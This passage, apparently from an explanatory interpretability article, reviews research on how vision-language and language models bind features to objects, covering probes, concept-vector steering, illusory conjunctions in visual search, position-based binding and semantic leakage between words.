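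Qwen's 0.63 is not evidence of a partly conjunctive code. Both tables give each combination a similarity of 1 with itself, so they correlate with each other. If the compositional table gives a similarity of 0.5 to pairs with one shared feature and 0 to pairs with none, its correlation with the conjunctive table is 0.63, so a perfectly compositional model would have the same score.

### Where a model keeps binding information

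A model with a compositional code can still bind features if it keeps the objects' states at separate positions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much this matters. They describe a picture with two lists. *F* records which features are present, and *O* records which combinations of features are present as objects. The pictures with a green hose and a brown snake and with a brown hose and a green snake have the same *F* but different *O*. If *Z* is the model's representation, the *binding information* is the mutual information I(O; Z), and the part that goes beyond knowing the features is

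I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z).

Their main test used pictures of 18 coloured shapes, drawn from eight colours and eight shapes. The uncertainty about which combinations a picture contained was 39.9 bits. They trained probes on the states of the vision model DINOv2 and estimated the information from the probes' losses:

| States and probe | Binding information | Share of the 39.9 bits | Beyond the features |
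|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector, linear | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.3 bits |
| Summary vector, quadratic | 17.9 bits | 44.9% | 12.5 bits |
| Summary vector, deep network | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 13.9 bits |
| All patch vectors, attention | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 31.0 bits |

The single summary vector apparently holds less than half of the binding information, though a better probe might recover more, since these estimates are lower bounds. The linear probe recovered almost nothing beyond the features themselves. The quadratic probe did much better because it can multiply a reading for colour by a reading for shape, which a linear probe can't.

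If a picture contains several objects, such as a snake and a hose, a linear probe on the summary vector might detect "snake" and "coiled" without showing which object is coiled. The patch vectors are a better place to look for that information. But Huang and colleagues point out that their probes measure what can be decoded, which the model may not use.

### Concept vectors from single objects

If a compositional code gives similar objects overlapping representations, the amount of overlap might predict which objects a model confuses. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using the 256 vectors per image that the projector passes to the language model.

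They made pictures of single shapes, using 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes, at 81 positions. For each combination, they averaged the relevant states, subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length 1. This *concept vector* estimates the direction that encodes, for example, "red square". They made vectors for single colours in the same way.

For comparison, they trained linear probes on pictures with many shapes and used the probes' directions as concept vectors. They also tried a restricted version that kept only the ten main directions of variation among the 36 probe vectors, because a compositional code for six colours and six shapes needs only five dimensions for colour and five for shape.

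They then tested whether the vectors could change what the models reported. For 60 photographs of everyday objects, they used the kind of exchange described earlier to replace the object's colour with another in the model's states, then asked the model for the colour. For synthetic pictures, they exchanged one combination for another and counted this as a success only if the model reported the new object, no longer reported the old one, and still reported a third object correctly.

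| Vectors | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour in photographs: probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Colour in photographs: restricted probe | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Colour in photographs: mean-based | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Combination: probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Combination: restricted probe | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Combination: mean-based | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

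The colour probes were right at least 99.6% of the time on new pictures, so poor accuracy doesn't explain the probes' failure to steer. Savietto and colleagues suggest that the probes learned shortcuts, directions that separate the training classes but don't match the model's own representation.

Even when a probe uses no shortcut, its direction can be a poor choice for steering because adding it can change other features too. In the invented network used earlier, the dot product of a state with (0, 0, 1.25) gives the exact amount of "snake", but the network encodes "snake" along (0.6, 0, 0.8). Adding a vector of length 3 along the probe direction changes the hose's state from (2, 3, 0) to (2, 3, 3). The new state contains 3.75 units of "snake", but its "coiled" coefficient has fallen from 2 to −0.25.

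The two kinds of vector also came from different pictures, which could explain some of the gap but not all of it. Another probe was trained on the same crowded pictures as the original probe, but it averaged all the patches first. It was less accurate on Qwen2.5-VL than the original (88.3% against 99.9%), yet it steered combinations successfully 53.5% of the time, while the original never did.

A preliminary experiment with shapes is more relevant to the snake. In photographs of objects with a recognisable shape, the mean-based vectors succeeded only 19.7% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL, 1.1% in InternVL2.5 and 25.8% in Gemma 3. Savietto and colleagues suggest that flat synthetic shapes differ too much from shapes in photographs. The concept "snake" depends on shape at least as much as colour, so a snake vector made from simple drawings might not work on photographs either.

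### Searching among similar objects

The concept vectors were compositional. Two objects with the same colour or the same shape had more similar vectors than two objects with neither in common, and the particular colour or shape they shared made little difference. Savietto and colleagues therefore expected a target to be harder to find when the other objects shared its features.

They asked the models questions such as "Is there a purple heart in the image?" about pictures with 2 to 40 other shapes, the *distractors*. For each picture, they took the cosine between the target's vector and that of the most similar distractor. They grouped the pictures into bins by this value and correlated it with the accuracy in each bin:

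| Model | Correlation with the target present | Correlation with the target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | −0.90 | −0.83 |
| InternVL2.5 | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Gemma 3 | −0.97 | −0.69 |

Similar distractors made the models miss the target when it was present and report it when it was absent. Savietto and colleagues call the false reports illusory conjunctions and attribute both types of error to interference between overlapping vectors.

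That name assumes that the model combined features of two objects, such as the colour of a purple star and the shape of a blue heart. But the model might have mistaken the purple star for a purple heart. One could test this by comparing pictures that contain purple stars and blue hearts with pictures that contain purple stars but no hearts. If the model falsely reports a purple heart equally often in both, it need not have combined features to make these errors.

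### Does the overlap cause the errors?

The correlations are high partly because they are calculated from averages. In an invented example, accuracy falls in equal steps from 95% to 75% over five equally spaced bins of equal size. The correlation over the bins is −1, but over individual pictures it is only −0.20, because most of the variation between right and wrong answers is unrelated to similarity. A steady fall from 95% to 94% would also give −1 over the bins. Correlations over bins therefore measure how regular the relation is, but not how many errors it accounts for.

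The design largely prevents another possible source of correlation, the number of objects. A crowded picture is harder to search, and more distractors can mean a greater chance that one closely resembles the target. Savietto and colleagues varied the number of distractors separately from the share that had one of the target's features, using nearly every combination. Each picture also contained just four kinds of object (except those with two distractors), so a picture with 40 distractors had about as many chances of a close match as one with four.

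The number of distractors may still have some influence. When a quarter of the distractors share a feature with the target, a picture with four distractors has one such object, which matches either the colour or the shape. A picture with eight has two, so there can be one of each, and the measure uses the closer match. Pictures with two distractors are also slightly overrepresented among those without shared features, because a quarter of two isn't a whole number. These effects are probably small, but Savietto and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for each number of objects, which would show whether they are.

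The harder problem is that the cosine nearly restates how many features two objects share. Any theory in which shared features cause confusion predicts the same correlations, even if the confusion arises much later, when the language model compares the objects with the question. A sharper test would hold the shared features constant. If a purple heart's vector is closer to a red heart's than to a yellow heart's, red hearts should cause more errors than yellow ones. But the vectors' similarity depended little on which feature two objects shared, so there may be little variation to test.

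A more informative test would be to push the distractors' states away from the target's vector and check whether false reports become rarer, using changes of equal size in other directions as a control. The steering experiments show that the vectors influence the models' answers, but not that overlap between the vectors causes the errors in search.

### Neighbouring colours

Colours provide a finer test because they vary continuously. Savietto and colleagues computed concept vectors for 100 evenly spaced hues and found that the vectors formed a distorted circle where, for example, the hues people call "green" were close together. The similarity between vectors fell as the hues moved apart on the colour wheel, up to about 90°, but rose slightly again at some larger distances.

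The patterns of similarity in the three models correlated at 0.93 to 0.98. Such close agreement would be very unlikely if each model had packed its colours into the available dimensions at random, so the overlaps are mostly structural rather than incidental.

In the next task, a model saw four to twelve coloured squares labelled with letters and had to choose the one most similar to a query colour. Savietto and colleagues measured the model's confidence as the logit of its chosen letter minus the average logit of the other letters. They also calculated how much more similar the chosen colour was to the query colour than the other colours were. This difference correlated with confidence at 0.78 to 0.84, depending on the model, when similarity was based on concept vectors, and at 0.60 to 0.66 when it was based on distance on the colour wheel. The two similarity measures predicted the model's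 choice about equally well, with 67 to 75% accuracy.

The colour wheel is a weak baseline, however. Equal steps on it don't look equal to people, who also see a wide range of greens as similar. A measure designed to match human colour perception might predict the models' confidence as well as the concept vectors do. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the concept vectors' advantage comes from the models' internal geometry.

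### Attention to the wrong objects

Attention offers one way for overlapping codes to cause errors. It turns dot products into weights by exponentiating and normalising them. Suppose a model searches for a green T among 50 letters, and each matching feature adds 1 to a letter's score. If 33 distractors share one feature with the target and 16 share none, the target gets e²/(e² + 33e + 16), or 6.5% of the attention, while the 33 near-matches together get 79%. With a conjunctive code that gave the target a score of 2 and everything else 0, the target would get 13%, and the near-matches would get no more attention per letter than the rest. (These scores are invented.)

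Haputhanthri and colleagues measured attention in pictures of this kind and found that Qwen2.5-VL attended more to distractors that shared a feature with the target than to those that shared none. They conclude that this interference causes binding errors, but the measurement alone doesn't establish that, because a model that searches well would also attend most to the near-matches it needs to check. Comparing attention in pictures the model got right with attention in those it got wrong would be more informative.

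They also trained the model to point, by writing down the coordinates, shape and colour of one object after another before answering. After this training, it attended less to distractors and more to the target. They trained a second copy to answer directly. Both models were nearly perfect on searches with one target, as in training, but only the pointing model stayed accurate when the picture had several targets. In a counting task, the models were trained on pictures with at most ten objects, and the direct model's accuracy fell to 0% on pictures with more.

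This is good evidence that handling objects one at a time helps a model generalise. It is weaker evidence about binding, because extra targets should make a search easier, and a model that fails on them has probably learned a shortcut from its training pictures. But the coordinates did matter, since versions that wrote dots instead did worse at counting.

### Position as an index

A model can also bind features by location. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found such a mechanism in Qwen2-VL 7B. They gave the model a picture of several coloured shapes and a caption describing all but one, which the model had to describe. At the end of the caption, the model's state first encoded where that object was, most clearly around layer 19, and later what it looked like. Patching suggested that two groups of attention heads do this. One, mainly in layers 18 to 21,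 works out the position, and the other, mainly in layers 21 to 27, retrieves the features at that position.

In a stronger test, they changed only the position information. Attention finds a patch by its *key*, a vector computed from the patch's state. They estimated how keys differ between two locations by averaging over many pictures, so that the objects' own features would largely cancel:

*D* = average of (key at B − key at A)

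They then added *D* to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from those of the object at B. When asked for the colour of the first object, the model usually gave the colour of the second. The swap was 93 to 99% effective in layers 21 to 28 and much less effective in earlier layers. It did not change the vectors that carry the features, so the model made a binding error even though the contents of the two objects' states stayed the same.

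If a picture contains both a hose and a snake and a model describes the hose as scaly, the model's representation of the hose may contain "scaly", or the model may have retrieved the feature from the snake's position. Measuring "scaly" at the hose's patches helps to distinguish the two, because the reading should be raised only in the first case.

Assouel and colleagues also found that the position signal was weaker when objects shared features. In a 4 × 4 grid, accuracy was 79% with mostly distinct objects and 59% when they came from four colours and four shapes. Replacing the final state at layer 18 with the average state for the same target position in the easier pictures raised accuracy from 59% to 70%. In a 3 × 3 grid, the same change raised accuracy from 89% to 94%, compared with 99% for distinct objects.

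So about half of the loss depends on what that state encodes by layer 18. However, the replacement state also contained information about where to look, so the original error could have occurred earlier, when the model matched the caption to the objects and identified which one was missing. Assouel and colleagues say they don't know why shared features weaken the position signal, and they studied only one model.

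### Semantic leakage in text

Words can influence each other in a similar way. Given "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", GPT-4o continued with "eucalyptus leaves". In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this *semantic leakage*, where a word's meaning influences text it should have no bearing on. The meaning can be one that the prompt doesn't use. After a sentence in which someone gave a project "the green light", GPT-3.5 chose a bright green envelope for an invitation.

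They wrote 109 prompts, each with a control that left out the leaking concept, such as "His favorite food is". They gave the prompts to 13 models from the GPT and Llama families and measured how similar each output was to the concept. A pair of outputs scores

- 1 if the output of the test prompt is closer to the concept,
- 0 if the output of the control prompt is closer,
- 0.5 if they are equally close.

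The average is the *Leak-Rate*, and 50% means no leakage. All 13 models scored above 50% on all three automatic measures of similarity, with rates from 61.2% to 85.5%. Llama models trained to follow instructions generally leaked more than the versions without that training. When people who didn't know the study's purpose judged the outputs of Llama 3 70B Instruct, its rate was 66.7%, somewhat below the 71.2% to 77.3% from the automatic measures. Leakage also occurred in Chinese and Hebrew.

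A Leak-Rate includes outputs that land closer to the concept by chance, so it can be higher than the share of outputs that leak. If 54% of GPT-4o's outputs leaked and the other 46% were equally likely to fall on either side, its Leak-Rate would be 77%, close to the 76.9% it had on one measure. The rate also ignores how much closer an output is to the concept, so a slight shift counts as much as "eucalyptus leaves".

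*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) found leakage even when the two sentences in a prompt were about different people, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models tested leaked on such prompts, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person, so building a coherent picture of one person does not fully explain the leakage. Next-token probabilities showed a similar effect with gender stereotypes. The prompts used 124 concepts associated with women or with men, such as a cosmetics store. When a person merely encountered the concept, such as by walking past the store, the log-odds shifted towards the stereotyped pronoun by 81% as much as when the person engaged with it, such as by shopping there, averaged over all the concepts and four models.

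These results count against the single-person explanation, but they don't show that all words in the context leak equally. A writer who mentions Henry's koalas just before Michael's food usually has a reason, and a model trained on human writing may have learned to connect the two. Placing the koalas in a separate, clearly unrelated document within the same prompt would test whether the leakage depends on such a connection.

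### From leaked words to internal states

Leak-Rates measure outputs, so they can't show where the influence arises. A test on internal states could use the prompt "Henry likes garden hoses. Michael's favourite animal is the", with "garden tools" replacing "garden hoses" in the control. If the logit for "snake" rises relative to "rabbit", "snake" could have entered at several places.

A researcher can take a snake reading at each word. A higher reading at "hoses" would mean that the state for that word already carries "snake", perhaps as associated knowledge. If the reading rises at "Michael's" but not at "hoses", the feature appeared when information from the first sentence reached the second. If it rises only at the last word, the model may have combined "hoses" and "animal" there, much as it might choose "snake" as the animal that best matches "long and coiled". Interference could produce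 any of these readings, so the controls for photographs apply here too.

Patching can then test which reading matters. Replacing the state at "hoses" with the one at "tools" should remove the leakage if later layers still depend on that position. If the replacement works in early layers but not in later ones, the information has already moved to other positions, and the researcher can repeat the test at "Michael's" and at the last word.

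*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured both internal states and outputs when prompts told models to avoid a concept. The models largely stopped mentioning the concept, but it could still be recovered from their internal states, and their outputs remained closer to it in meaning than outputs for prompts without the concept.

Features also leak between objects in image generators. Gonen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the prompt "a zebra and a street" made DALL-E 2 draw a zebra crossing. *DeLeaker* reduces such leakage by changing the attention maps during image generation, weakening excessive attention between different objects and strengthening each object's own identity. On a new dataset of 1,130 human-checked examples, it reduced leakage more than all the methods it was compared with, without making the images worse. Features therefore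 probably pass between objects partly through attention in these generators. But because the method makes both changes together, its success doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from weakening attention between objects.
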